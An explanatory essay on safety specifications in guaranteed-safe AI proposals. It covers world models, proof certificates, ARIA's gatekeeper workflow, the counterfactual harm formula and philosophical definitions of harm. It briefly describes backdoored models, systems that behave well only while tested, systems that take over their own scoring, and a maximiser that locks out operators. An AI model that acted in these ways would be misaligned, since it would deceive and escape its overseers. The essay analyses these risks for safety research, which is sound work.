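# Safety specifications in guaranteed-safe AI proposals

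## What guaranteed-safe AI proposes

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems with a mathematical upper bound on the probability that they cause an unacceptable outcome. The bound holds within a model of the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) and described the three parts its members share. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change the world. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that establishes whether, or with what probability, the system meets the specification in the world model. A proof gives no protection against dangers the specification leaves out, so safety depends heavily on what people include in it.

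### Why tests are not enough

Developers judge the safety of large AI models mainly by testing them. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes the two usual methods. In an evaluation, or "eval", testers put a fixed set of questions to the model, sample its answers, estimate how often they are unsafe, and approve the model if the rate is low enough. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst output they can, and the model passes if they find nothing unsafe. Both methods can uncover a fault, but finding none is weak evidence that none exists, because the public will phrase requests in ways the testers never thought of. Users will also build the model into larger programs, and there are even more possible arrangements than possible questions.

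ChatGPT is the standard example. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated it for several months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They add that whoever trains a model could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

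Testing can produce a numerical estimate of a failure rate. The paper suggests that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That is a bit generous, because a car that fails once in a million miles on average has about a 37% chance of completing such a test without a failure. A bigger problem is that the estimate holds only while driving conditions stay the same. Human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and the earlier test would then be a poor guide to the failure rate. A powerful AI system would change its surroundings far more than a car does.

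Nobody can yet reliably look inside an AI system to see what it is trying to do, though that would be the obvious remedy. A system that human raters scored highly in training may have learned to do what the raters wanted, or it may have learned to get high scores by any means, including taking control of the scoring. The two kinds of system look alike until the second has a chance to get high scores without doing what the raters wanted.

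Guaranteed-safe proposals try to avoid the question of why an AI system might behave badly. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, Dalrymple (davidad) argues that researchers have many explanations for why a capable system might do so in a new situation, but that what matters is the bad behaviour itself. If a checking procedure covers everything the system could do in the model and finds no violation, it has ruled out the bad behaviour whichever explanation is correct, and researchers don't need to understand the system's inner workings.

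Supporters often compare this with civil engineering. According to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is fair up to a point, but it overlooks the lack of agreement on what counts as unsafe behavior in an AI system, a problem engineers don't face when deciding whether a bridge has collapsed.

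### The parts at work in an electricity grid

One of the uses Dalrymple proposes for an early demonstration is balancing an electricity grid with a neural network. The network would set how much power each plant and battery supplies from moment to moment.

The *state* of the modelled grid is a list of numbers describing it at one instant: the output of each generator, the load on each line, the charge in each battery, the frequency of the current. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states the grid passes through, say second by second over a day. A *predicate* is a formal condition that is true or false of a state or a trajectory, such as "the hospital has no power" or "this line carried more than its rated current for over a minute".

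The world model contains the rules that lead from one state to the next, including the physics of the power lines, the habits of consumers, the chance that a storm brings down a pylon, and the effect of the controller's commands. In its simplest form, the specification identifies bad trajectories with a predicate and limits their probability. It might require that the probability of the hospital losing power on a given day be at most one in a million. Ben Goldhaber, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, used a similar figure for power infrastructure when he discussed the framework on *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

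Some rules need no world model. An engineer can check "Never order a generator to exceed its rated output" by studying the controller alone, because the rule concerns only the controller's commands. The hospital rule does need a world model, because what happens in the hospital also depends on the wires, the weather and electricity demand after the command goes out. The same is true of almost any rule about physical safety.

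The remaining component, the verifier, relies on the idea of a *proof*, a chain of steps in which each follows from the assumptions or from earlier steps by a fixed rule. A simple example shows what a proof adds to a simulation. Suppose the state is a single number, the grid's deviation from its proper frequency of 50 hertz. Each second the controller cancels half of the deviation, and then changes in demand push the frequency up or down by at most 0.1 hertz. The claim is that a grid that starts within 0.2 hertz of the target will always stay within 0.2 hertz. If the deviation is at most 0.2 hertz, halving it leaves at most 0.1, and the push adds at most 0.1, so the deviation is still at most 0.2 a second later. The same reasoning applies to every second that follows. This argument covers every possible sequence of pushes, of which there are infinitely many, whereas simulating a million days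 checks only a million sequences.

Suppose the model also allows a push of more than 0.1 hertz, with a probability of at most one in a billion in any given second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the probability that the grid leaves the band during a day is at most 86,400 in a billion, or about one in 11,600. This is a simple example of a quantitative safety guarantee, and it depends entirely on the one-in-a-billion figure. If a real power station fails and shifts the frequency by a full hertz, there may still be a blackout, even though the proof is valid.

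A *proof certificate* is a record of why a claim holds that a small trusted program can check. In the toy case, the certificate is the band from 49.8 to 50.2 hertz. Somebody had to think of the band, but a checker only needs to confirm that the grid starts inside it and that one step cannot carry the grid out. For a real network with a neural controller, the search for a certificate may be enormous, but checking one takes far less computation. Dalrymple and colleagues compare a certificate to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. They estimate that a basic proof checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written code.

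Because proofs are easier to check than to find, people can use proofs from an AI system that nobody trusts. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, so people can check its proofs without knowing anything about its intentions. This argument is sound for the proof but does not extend to the assumptions. An untrustworthy system that helped write the assumptions could do harm even if every step in its proofs were valid.

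"Guaranteed" covers more than strict proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Level 0 offers no quantitative guarantee, and the lower levels consist of different kinds of testing. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for a human to read. They want level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. Level 8 is an estimate with a known limit on how much of the system's behaviour the search has not yet covered. In a revised text of his thesis, Dalrymple also accepts level 7, where the estimate becomes correct only as computing time grows without limit, if the method also actively searches for the worst cases.

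### The gatekeeper workflow

Dalrymple wrote the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research. The thesis is the most detailed early plan for combining the parts. Its central idea is a "gatekeeper", an AI-assisted workflow that lets an autonomous system act only once the system is shown to meet its specification.

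Developers start from a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and retrain copies of it for separate jobs. One copy discusses risks and benefits with groups of people as they deliberate, and turns the results into proposed changes, or "patches", to the specification. For the grid, residents, hospital managers and the network operator might agree on how rare blackouts must be and whose supply to protect first. Other copies work on the world model. One questions trusted experts, another reads scientific papers, and others use measurements.

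These patches go into a version control system, which software teams use to record changes to their code, and humans audit each one before it takes effect. The result is a full specification and a set of starting conditions that the guarantee has to cover. For the grid, these might include a windless January evening with a major line already out of service.

The second half of the workflow is mostly automatic. Developers train the controller by trial and error, in a way that also makes it easier to verify, while another AI system searches for a proof. If the search finds a case where the controller breaks the specification, that case can be used in further training. Dalrymple limits the AI systems that help with the specification and the model to roughly human level, but allows the systems in this half to be "potentially strongly superhuman", presumably because their work must pass the checker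 before it is accepted.

The checker is a simple, formally verified program. It checks whether the certificate shows that, for every starting condition $C$ in the set $I$, the probability that the trajectory is unsafe is at most $p$. The controller may be used on the grid only if the certificate passes and the stakeholders decide that the system's benefits outweigh its risks. Dalrymple also wants monitors that compare incoming data with the world model while the system runs. These would catch some cases where the real grid differs from the model, and a simpler backup controller could then take over.

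This design guards against bad proofs better than it guards against bad specifications. A checker that is very hard to fool tests each proof for mistakes or dishonesty, but only human reviewers can catch a mistaken specification, and they are reading formal text that an AI system helped to draft. Nora Ammann accepts this in the 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*. She writes that as machines take over the search for proofs, what people have to trust narrows to the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans must audit with the most care. Ammann now directs the programme, which has since shifted its money from training AI models to verification tools.

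### Where the proposals came from

The workflow's division of labour comes from Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford. In *The Open Agency Model*, he objects to picturing advanced AI as one opaque agent that makes secret plans and carries them out. He would split the work among separate roles. Some models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose with the critics' help, and task-specific systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps under independent monitoring. Most proposals are discarded. The same powerful model could fill several roles, because safety is supposed to come from how the roles relate.

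Dalrymple published his Open Agency Architecture on 20 December 2022. Its name and many of its broad ideas came from Drexler, as *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explainer from April 2023, acknowledges. Dalrymple added the mathematics. People would agree on a formal model of the world and on formal statements of what they want from it, and an algorithm would check any plan against both before anyone acted on it.

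Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research approach the problem through computer security. Their 2023 paper builds on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and they want computer chips that run only such software. They expect the deployed software to be mostly ordinary code, because they think neural networks are too messy to verify, whereas Dalrymple hopes to verify the networks themselves. The two plans divide work between people and machines in similar ways. Tegmark and Omohundro would leave discovering algorithms and writing the code and proofs largely to AI, while people would remain responsible for the specification, with help from AI. They suggest starting with easier specifications, such as a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials, before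 working out how to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct".

At the November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, Dalrymple, Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell discovered how similar their plans were. ARIA's thesis followed in early 2024, and in May seventeen authors published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They disagree about how to build the components, and they present the framework as one part of a portfolio that still includes testing.

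ARIA funded the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which was to get £59 million, according to The Next Web's report at its launch, *'British DARPA' to build AI gatekeepers for 'quantitative safety guarantees'* (2024). The agency chooses its projects independently, although the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sponsors it, and it gives programme directors wide freedom to design their programmes. Over £500 million has been committed to its programmes, according to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026).

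### What the specification has to settle

A grid is a relatively easy case because its engineers already have a fair idea of which outcomes they must prevent. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that other cases are harder. For example, a chatbot might be required never to give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what harm is. Yet the proposals require somebody to specify such things in a form that a machine can check.

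Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI hope to avoid needing a complete account of human values. In a 2022 post, Dalrymple looks for a formal property that would keep the most important bad outcomes within limits and secure a minimum of good ones, leaving the rest of what people want for later. This may not be a smaller task, because deciding which outcomes to include and what counts as a violation may bring back most of the old disagreements about values. It is also unsettled what the specification should contain and who would write it on behalf of everyone who will live with the risks it permits.

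## The mathematical form of a safety specification

A verifier needs a mathematical description of whatever people decide to forbid. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al.) gives the general form of this description in Definition A.1 (B.1 in the July 2024 revision). The definition is short and very general, and it leaves open several choices that matter a lot in practice.

### The definition

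The definition begins with the actions $A$ that the AI system can take, the states $S$ that the world can be in, and the observations $O$ that the system can receive. A policy $\pi$ takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability distribution over its next action. For the grid controller, the policy turns a history of meter readings and commands into the next command. $\Pi$ is the set of all policies.

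A world model is a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)).$$

$\Delta(O \times S)$ is the set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state, and $\mathcal{P}$ means that the model returns a set of these distributions. If the returned set has one member, this is an ordinary probabilistic model. A larger set expresses Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty with no single probability attached. For example, the modellers might know that a sensor fails on between one day in 100,000 and one day in 5,000, but have no grounds for saying where in that range the true rate lies.

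A safety specification is a function

$$\psi : \Pi \times M \to [0,1],$$

where $M$ is the set of all world models. It assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model. For the hospital rule, the number could be the probability that the hospital loses power during the day. Since the model may return many distributions, there may be many such probabilities, and the definition doesn't fix how to get from them to one number. Taking the worst is the cautious choice. Dalrymple and colleagues describe something like it for human behaviour: the model can list a set of ways people might behave, and the verifier then has to check the specification for every one of them.

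The verifier $V_\psi$ computes or estimates $\psi(\pi, m)$. It returns a set of numbers because the exact value often can't be computed. The earlier proof that the grid leaves its frequency band with a probability of at most 86,400 in a billion would give the interval from 0 to 0.0000864. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's answer lies in "some permissible set", which reflects the risk threshold. If people tolerate a risk of one in a million, the permissible set runs from 0 to $10^{-6}$. The definition doesn't specify who chooses this threshold.

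In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs and machines, a safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, so any violation occurs at a definite moment. "This power line never carries more than its rated current" is a safety property. "After a blackout, power eventually returns" isn't, because power might still return however long the blackout has lasted. Dalrymple and colleagues note that they use "safety" more broadly, for the most important specifications of correct behaviour. Their examples include what many engineers would call performance requirements, such as precise diagnoses and effective treatment advice from a medical diagnosis system, and efficient allocation of computing power in a data centre.

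### How a specification differs from a reward function

Much of the research on AI safety describes good behaviour with a reward function instead. This is a rule $R(s,a)$ that gives a number for each state and action. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by trial and error to get a high expected total, usually one in which later rewards count for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t), \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

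For simple rules, safety specifications and reward functions are closely related. An engineer can turn the hospital rule into a reward function by recording in the state whether the hospital has already lost power that day and giving a penalty of 1 for the first loss. Without discounting, the expected penalty over the day equals the probability of a loss, and the specification puts an upper limit on that probability. Dalrymple and colleagues count bounded reward functions as a special case of safety specifications.

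Two rules are harder to express as a single reward than one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that a single reward function can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of them. Suppose the specification limits the daily risk of a hospital outage to one in a million and the daily risk of an overloaded line to one in a thousand. A designer who wants a single score might set a penalty of 1000 for an outage and 1 for an overload. Controller A is exactly at both limits, so its expected penalty is $1000 \times 10^{-6} + 10^{-3} = 0.002$. Controller B never overloads the line but has an outage risk of 1.9 in a million, so its expected penalty is 0.0019. B gets the better score, though only A meets both limits. Other weights don't help, because a large enough reduction in one risk will always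 offset a small enough breach of the other limit.

Skalse and Abate found the same failure, apart from degenerate cases, in objectives that count how many thresholds a policy meets and in objectives that maximise one reward subject to a minimum on another. Their theorem concerns the ranking of all policies. The problem is much easier if designers only need the right policy to score highest, because for any policy that always takes the same action in a given state, some reward function makes that policy optimal. Skalse and Abate think the full ranking matters more, since training on a complicated problem rarely finds the best policy and the reward has to rank the others correctly. A verifier only has to separate policies that pass from policies that fail, but a weighted score gets that wrong too, because any cut-off lenient enough to pass A also passes B.

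Some requirements are even less like reward functions. A probabilistic temporal logic is a formal language for statements about when things happen and how likely they are. An engineer can use one to specify that whenever a line fails, the hospital has power again within a minute with probability at least 0.9999. Dalrymple expects the properties of interest in the Safeguarded AI programme to typically have this form: if one condition holds at one time, the probability that another condition holds at another time lies within a stated range.

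A hyperproperty compares several trajectories. An example is the requirement that two households with the same contract and the same demand get the same supply, whoever lives there. A breach cannot be detected from one household's record alone. Skalse and Abate add modal tasks, which depend on what a system *could* have done. Their example is the instruction that it should always be able to return to where it started. For a grid, operators might require that the controller could hand back manual control at any moment, even when nobody wants it.

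A counterfactual query is about what would have happened under a different action in the same circumstances. *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi and Paoletti, 2022) develops a temporal logic for such queries. Given a record of one run, a user can calculate how likely an outcome would have been under another policy. This requires first translating the decision process into a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and outside randomness.

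The translation is necessary because ordinary transition probabilities don't determine counterfactuals. Suppose a resident has a one in a thousand chance of harm whether the controller is on or off. If the same accidents cause the harm either way, the controller makes no difference. If the two outcomes are independent, then about one time in a thousand the resident is harmed with the controller on but would have been unharmed with it off. A world model under Definition A.1 returns only transition probabilities, which are identical in both cases, so it can't distinguish the cases unless the modellers also include the outside randomness in its states.

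Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective and arranged them by what each can express. They also point out a practical drawback of replacing reward functions, since many existing methods for learning what people want assume that the objective is a reward function.

### Why the score must have a ceiling

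In one respect specifications are more restricted than reward functions, because they may not contain an unbounded score of the world, such as "the more electricity delivered, the better". Dalrymple and colleagues exclude such scores on the grounds that a specification that can be fully satisfied relieves optimisation pressure, since the system gains nothing more by pushing further once it has met the specification.

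A ceiling on the score does limit the influence of very unlikely outcomes. With an unbounded score, a one-in-a-million chance of scoring a billion is worth 1,000 on average. A system that maximises its expected score would choose that gamble over a certain 900, even though the gamble almost always scores nothing. If scores run from 0 to 1, a one-in-a-million chance can add at most a millionth to the expected score.

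However, a bounded score can still leave a system with no point at which to stop. Suppose the score is $1 - 2^{-x}$, where $x$ is the number of backup batteries. Every extra battery brings the score closer to 1, but it never reaches 1. Probabilities often behave this way in practice. A system trained to make blackouts as unlikely as possible could always do a little more, perhaps by taking over another substation or locking out another operator who might make a mistake. Many ordinary reward functions are also bounded. If no single reward exceeds 1 and each step counts for 99% of the one before, the total can't exceed 100, but that bound alone gives a maximiser no reason to stop early.

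The threshold relieves the pressure. If the limit is 10 in 100,000, controllers with risks of 6 in 100,000 and 3 in 100,000 both pass, and the lower risk gives no advantage.

Developers must still choose among the controllers that pass. In the August 2024 revision of his thesis, Dalrymple wants them to train policies for high performance in typical situations alongside the safety guarantee. Training for performance brings back the optimisation pressure. Suppose that keeping more power stations in reserve costs money and makes outages rarer. A controller trained hard to cut costs will reduce the reserve until the risk is just within the limit. If the specification covers hospitals but omits care homes, cutting off care homes doesn't count towards that risk, and training may well produce a controller that does so to save money.

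Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this danger. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the system is a strong planner. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the idea that optimisation pressure is much reduced. Their reason for expecting less pressure seems right for a threshold specification considered alone, but mostly wrong when developers also push the system to do its job as well as possible.

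Relieving the pressure throughout would require a task goal that, like the safety specification, can be satisfied rather than maximized. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents with such goals. The designer chooses a target set for several quantities, and the agent plans so that their expected totals fall inside it, without combining them into one score. The paper likens the trade-offs built into this target set to a safety specification. The agent still uses performance and safety criteria to choose among plans that meet the target, so some selection pressure remains, and the amount depends on how hard the agent searches. An older design, the quantilizer, picks at random from the top few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best.

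### The harm formula in the Safeguarded AI thesis

Dalrymple gives one worked formula in his 2024 thesis:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim \Omega}\Big(\exists v{:}V\;\; \text{Harmed}(v)\big(\text{WorldModel}(S \mapsto \text{AIController})(\omega)\big) \wedge \neg\,\text{Harmed}(v)\big(\text{WorldModel}(S \mapsto \text{DoNothing})(\omega)\big)\Big) < 10^{-4}$$

In words, the probability that the AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed had it done nothing must be below one in 10,000. The symbols work as follows:

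- $\omega$ is one complete way for everything outside the controller's control to turn out, including the weather, equipment faults and what customers do. $\Omega$ is the collection of all of these with their probabilities, and $\omega \sim \Omega$ means drawing one at random.
- $S$ is a slot in the world model for whatever is in charge (not the set of states, as in Definition A.1). $S \mapsto \text{AIController}$ puts the AI system in the slot, and $S \mapsto \text{DoNothing}$ puts in a controller that takes no action.
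- $\text{WorldModel}(\ldots)(\omega)$ is the trajectory that follows from that controller and that $\omega$.
- $V$ is the set of people, and $\exists v{:}V$ means "there is at least one person $v$". $\text{Harmed}(v)$ is a predicate that is true of a trajectory if $v$ comes to harm in it, and somebody has to define it separately.
- $\wedge$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not".
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the draws. The statement inside the brackets is true or false, counting as 1 or 0, so its average is the probability that it is true.

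The same $\omega$ appears in both halves of the formula, so it compares two runs of the same day, with the same storm and the same broken sensor, in which only the controller differs. This makes the formula a counterfactual query, so transition probabilities alone aren't enough to evaluate it.

The formula does not specify a time period, and the choice of period greatly affects how much risk it allows. If $10^{-4}$ is the limit for one day and days are independent, a controller exactly at the limit has about a 3.6% chance of breaching the condition at least once in a year.

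Ammann's 2026 version of the thesis still uses this form, even though the programme has changed direction. Its example of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of harm, relative to doing nothing.

### The formula on a toy grid

Suppose that a day on the grid can go in only four ways.

| Scenario | Probability | Harm under the AI | Harm if it does nothing | Counted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
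| Normal day | 0.999 | No | No | 0 |
| Storm | 0.0009 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Sensor fault | 0.00006 | Yes | No | 0.00006 |
| Prevented blackout | 0.00004 | No | Yes | 0 |

Only the sensor fault makes the statement in the brackets true. The counted risk is therefore $6 \times 10^{-5}$, which is below $10^{-4}$, so the system passes.

The blackouts this controller prevents don't affect its counted risk, which would still be $6 \times 10^{-5}$ if those days had been normal ones. The overall probability of harm is 0.00096 with the AI and 0.00094 without it, so the controller passes even though it makes the grid slightly more dangerous. A far better controller could fail. If it prevented a blackout on one day in 100 and caused one on two days in 10,000, it would prevent fifty blackouts for each one it caused, but its counted risk would be $2 \times 10^{-4}$, twice the limit.

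Ignoring benefits at this stage prevents developers from offsetting real harm with benefits that exist only in an optimistic model. Stakeholders still weigh benefits against risks in a separate step of the gatekeeper plan. But a system that passes the safety specification does not always make people safer.

The formula also doesn't account for how many people are harmed. The counted risk is $6 \times 10^{-5}$ whether the sensor fault injures one repair worker or a million people, but the expected number of extra victims per day is 0.00006 in the first case and 60 in the second. A specification could deal with this by setting several limits, stricter for larger accidents. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the societal risk curve, which describes how often accidents of various sizes happen, and a list of such formulas could encode one. In his August 2024 revision Dalrymple also refers readers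 to work by the computer scientist Joe Halpern and others on measuring the amount of harm.

The storm adds nothing to the total only because the same people are harmed either way. Suppose instead that the controller reroutes power during the storm and saves a whole town, but cuts off one house that would otherwise have kept its supply, and the person living there is harmed. That person would have been safe had the controller done nothing, so the storm's entire probability now counts. The total rises to $9.6 \times 10^{-4}$, almost ten times the limit, even though far fewer people are harmed.

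### When nobody knows the fault rate

So far every scenario has had one exact probability. Suppose instead that the engineers know only that the sensor fault has a daily probability between $10^{-5}$ and $2 \times 10^{-4}$, with normal days making up the difference. The world model now contains a set of distributions, one for each possible fault rate. The counted risk equals the fault rate, so it has the same range. Under Knightian uncertainty the guarantee has to hold for every distribution in the set, including the worst:

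$$\max_{P}\; P(\text{harm only under the AI}) = 2 \times 10^{-4} > 10^{-4}.$$

The guarantee fails because the engineers can no longer rule out a fault rate that breaks the limit, even though the controller hasn't changed and its true fault rate may still be $6 \times 10^{-5}$.

An engineer willing to assign probabilities to the fault rates could reach the opposite verdict. With a 90% probability of $6 \times 10^{-5}$ and a 10% probability of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, the average is $7.4 \times 10^{-5}$, and the system passes. Dalrymple wants a modelling language that can handle both kinds of uncertainty. The modellers then have to decide which unknowns they may average over and which they must treat as a worst case, and that decision alone can determine whether a system passes.

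Finding the worst case is trivial when only one quantity is unknown but hard when there are thousands, and Dalrymple's revised plan includes AI systems that search for it. The revision also mentions a less strict rule, minimax weighted expected regret, which weights each distribution in the set by its plausibility so that implausible ones matter less. The regret of an option is how much worse it does than the best option available, and the decision-maker picks the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. Dalrymple lists regret calculations among the operations that a specification language should support, but he doesn't work out how the harm formula would use them.

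A controller that does nothing passes however wide the uncertainty is. The two halves of the formula then describe the same trajectory, and since nobody can be both harmed and unharmed in it, the counted risk is exactly zero. As the modellers acknowledge more uncertainty, useful controllers begin to fail while the do-nothing controller still passes.

For the useful controller to pass, the engineers have to either narrow the range or change the grid. To narrow the range by observation, they would need about 30,000 days without a fault, or 82 years on a single grid, to be 95% confident that the rate is below $10^{-4}$. They could instead add a second sensor. If each sensor fails on a given day with a probability of at most $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and the failures are independent, both fail on the same day with a probability of at most $4 \times 10^{-8}$, far below the limit. But if the modellers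 can't rule out a common cause, such as a power surge that knocks out both sensors, the set includes distributions in which the sensors always fail together, and the worst case is $2 \times 10^{-4}$ again.

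## How harm is defined inside a specification

The harm formula in the Safeguarded AI thesis uses the predicate "Harmed" without defining it. Dalrymple notes only that modellers can write the definition in the same language as the rest of the world model. Choosing a definition is hard because philosophers don't agree on what harm is. The philosopher Ben Bradley called the notion a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved ones. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes him but still offers a formal definition, arguing that autonomous systems, unlike people, have no informal understanding of harm to rely on.

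### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of writing a specification from 0 to 7, by how much safety each would give if people managed to carry it out. For the grid controller, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Form of the specification | Grid example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system | Operators review recorded days and rate them |
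| 2 | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | "Keep residents safe", as a language model reads it |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | No line exceeds its rated current for over a minute |
| 4 | Formal logic, with neural networks supplying some concepts | The harm formula, with a network deciding who counts as harmed |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and humans audit | A definition of harm built from many audited clauses |
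| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A complete hand-written definition of harm |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in all contexts | A full value specification |

Level 3 is already routine in some industries. Engineers prove that robots avoid collisions with a given probability, and they verify security properties of medical-device software. A rule about electric current outranks "keep residents safe", even though it covers far less, probably because an engineer can see exactly what the rule forbids, while nobody can inspect how a black-box system will interpret the sentence.

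Dalrymple and colleagues think some levels don't support a strong guarantee. At level 0 a verifier has nothing to check. At level 1 the judges' approval covers only the behaviour they have seen, so it is a kind of testing. The harm formula can stay at level 3 if "harm" has a narrow local meaning, such as a hospital losing power, but it needs a higher level to cover harm in general.

Sometimes a specifier can leave a difficult concept out of the specification. Nobody can formally define what makes an image a picture of a pedestrian, so nobody can fully specify a car's object detector. But the specification for the whole car can require that it hit no one, which is a condition on the positions of the car and the people. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying safety at the level of the whole system where that works. It doesn't help much with a chatbot's advice, where the harm may take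 any form.

### Harm as a causal comparison

The formula already contains part of a theory of harm, because it asks whether a person would have been unharmed had the AI system done nothing. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account: an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a number. Suppose an agent takes action $a$ in circumstances $x$ and outcome $y$ follows. The harm, compared with a default action $\bar a$, is

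$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

Here $U$ measures how well off the person is, and $y^*$ runs over the outcomes that the default action might have produced. The sum is the average amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, counting outcomes where she would have been no better off as zero.

The main example Richens and colleagues give is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered untreated, so it harms 10% of patients, while treatment 1 harms nobody. They say doctors systematically favour treatment 1, whereas a rule based only on death rates would rank the two equally.

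If $U$ is 1 for an unharmed person and 0 for a harmed one, and the default is to do nothing, the expected value of $h$ for one person equals the probability in Dalrymple's formula. The formula therefore already includes the comparison that this definition provides, and somebody still has to specify $U$.

Richens and colleagues applied the measure to a model of how patients respond to different doses of the drug aripiprazole, based on data from randomised trials. Lowering the dose from the one with the greatest average effect could reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing the effect by only 2%. They also proved a theorem about systems that maximise a score based only on what happens, ignoring what would have happened otherwise. If people's preferences depend enough on outcomes, there is always some change in the environment that leads such a system to choose needlessly harmful actions, even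 if developers retrain it in the new environment. The theorem applies only to maximisers and assumes this definition of harm, so it doesn't show that every specification needs counterfactuals, but it gives some reason to accept the extra modelling they require.

The comparison fails when one harm prevents another. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern imagine a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before a rebel group would have killed everyone there. The refugees die in both trajectories, so the formula counts no harm. Similarly, if a grid controller cut a clinic's power minutes before a storm would have done so, the formula would count no harm.

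The definition that Beckers and colleagues propose deals with this case. They give each outcome a utility from 0 to 1 and set a default utility $d$, roughly what the person was entitled to expect. An action harms the person if two conditions hold:

- the utility of the outcome is below $d$;
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

An action can count as causing harm here even if the harm would have happened without it. For example, a bombing might kill refugees whom rebels would otherwise have killed. When modellers consider what would have happened without the bombing, they may hold some other facts as they actually were, including the fact that the rebels did not kill the refugees, who were already dead. The refugees then survive in the alternative without the bombing, so the bombing harmed them.

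Holding facts fixed can also imply harm where there seems to be none. Richens and colleagues reply with the case of a drowning soldier whose officer could swim out to him. The soldier will be shot by one enemy sniper if the officer tries, and by another if the officer stays. The officer stays and the soldier dies, as he would have either way. But if modellers hold fixed that the first sniper never fired, a rescue would have worked, so the definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier.

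The verdict can also depend on which alternatives the modellers include. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its driver, Bob. If the only other option was to keep going, which would have hurt Bob more, the car harmed him but did not "strictly" harm him. Strict harm also requires that the alternative would not have been worse. Bob thinks he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If the model includes alerting him as an option, and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. Dalrymple's formula counts no harm in either case, because Bob also gets hurt if the car does nothing.

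In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern measure the amount of harm as

$$\max\{0,\;\min(d,u(o'))-u(o)\},$$

where $o$ is the actual outcome and $o'$ is the better outcome that an alternative would have brought about. If several alternatives qualify, the largest value counts. For the two treatments, they set the default at being cured and compare each treatment with every other option. Treatment 2 then harms 20% of patients, because it caused every death that followed it. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% of its patients die and treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those. Richens and colleagues object that this compares a medicine with the best choice for each patient in hindsight, while medical practice usually compares it with a placebo.

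Both groups accept that the causal equations alone don't determine what counts as harm. Richens and colleagues give two stories with identical equations. In one, a thief steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents a better thief from stealing two. In the other, someone shoots Bob dead to spare him from being tortured to death. Many people would say that the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not. To get both answers, the modeller has to ignore the effect on the other wrongdoer in the first story and include it in the second. A specification for a general-purpose system would need a rule for making that choice in situations nobody has thought of yet.

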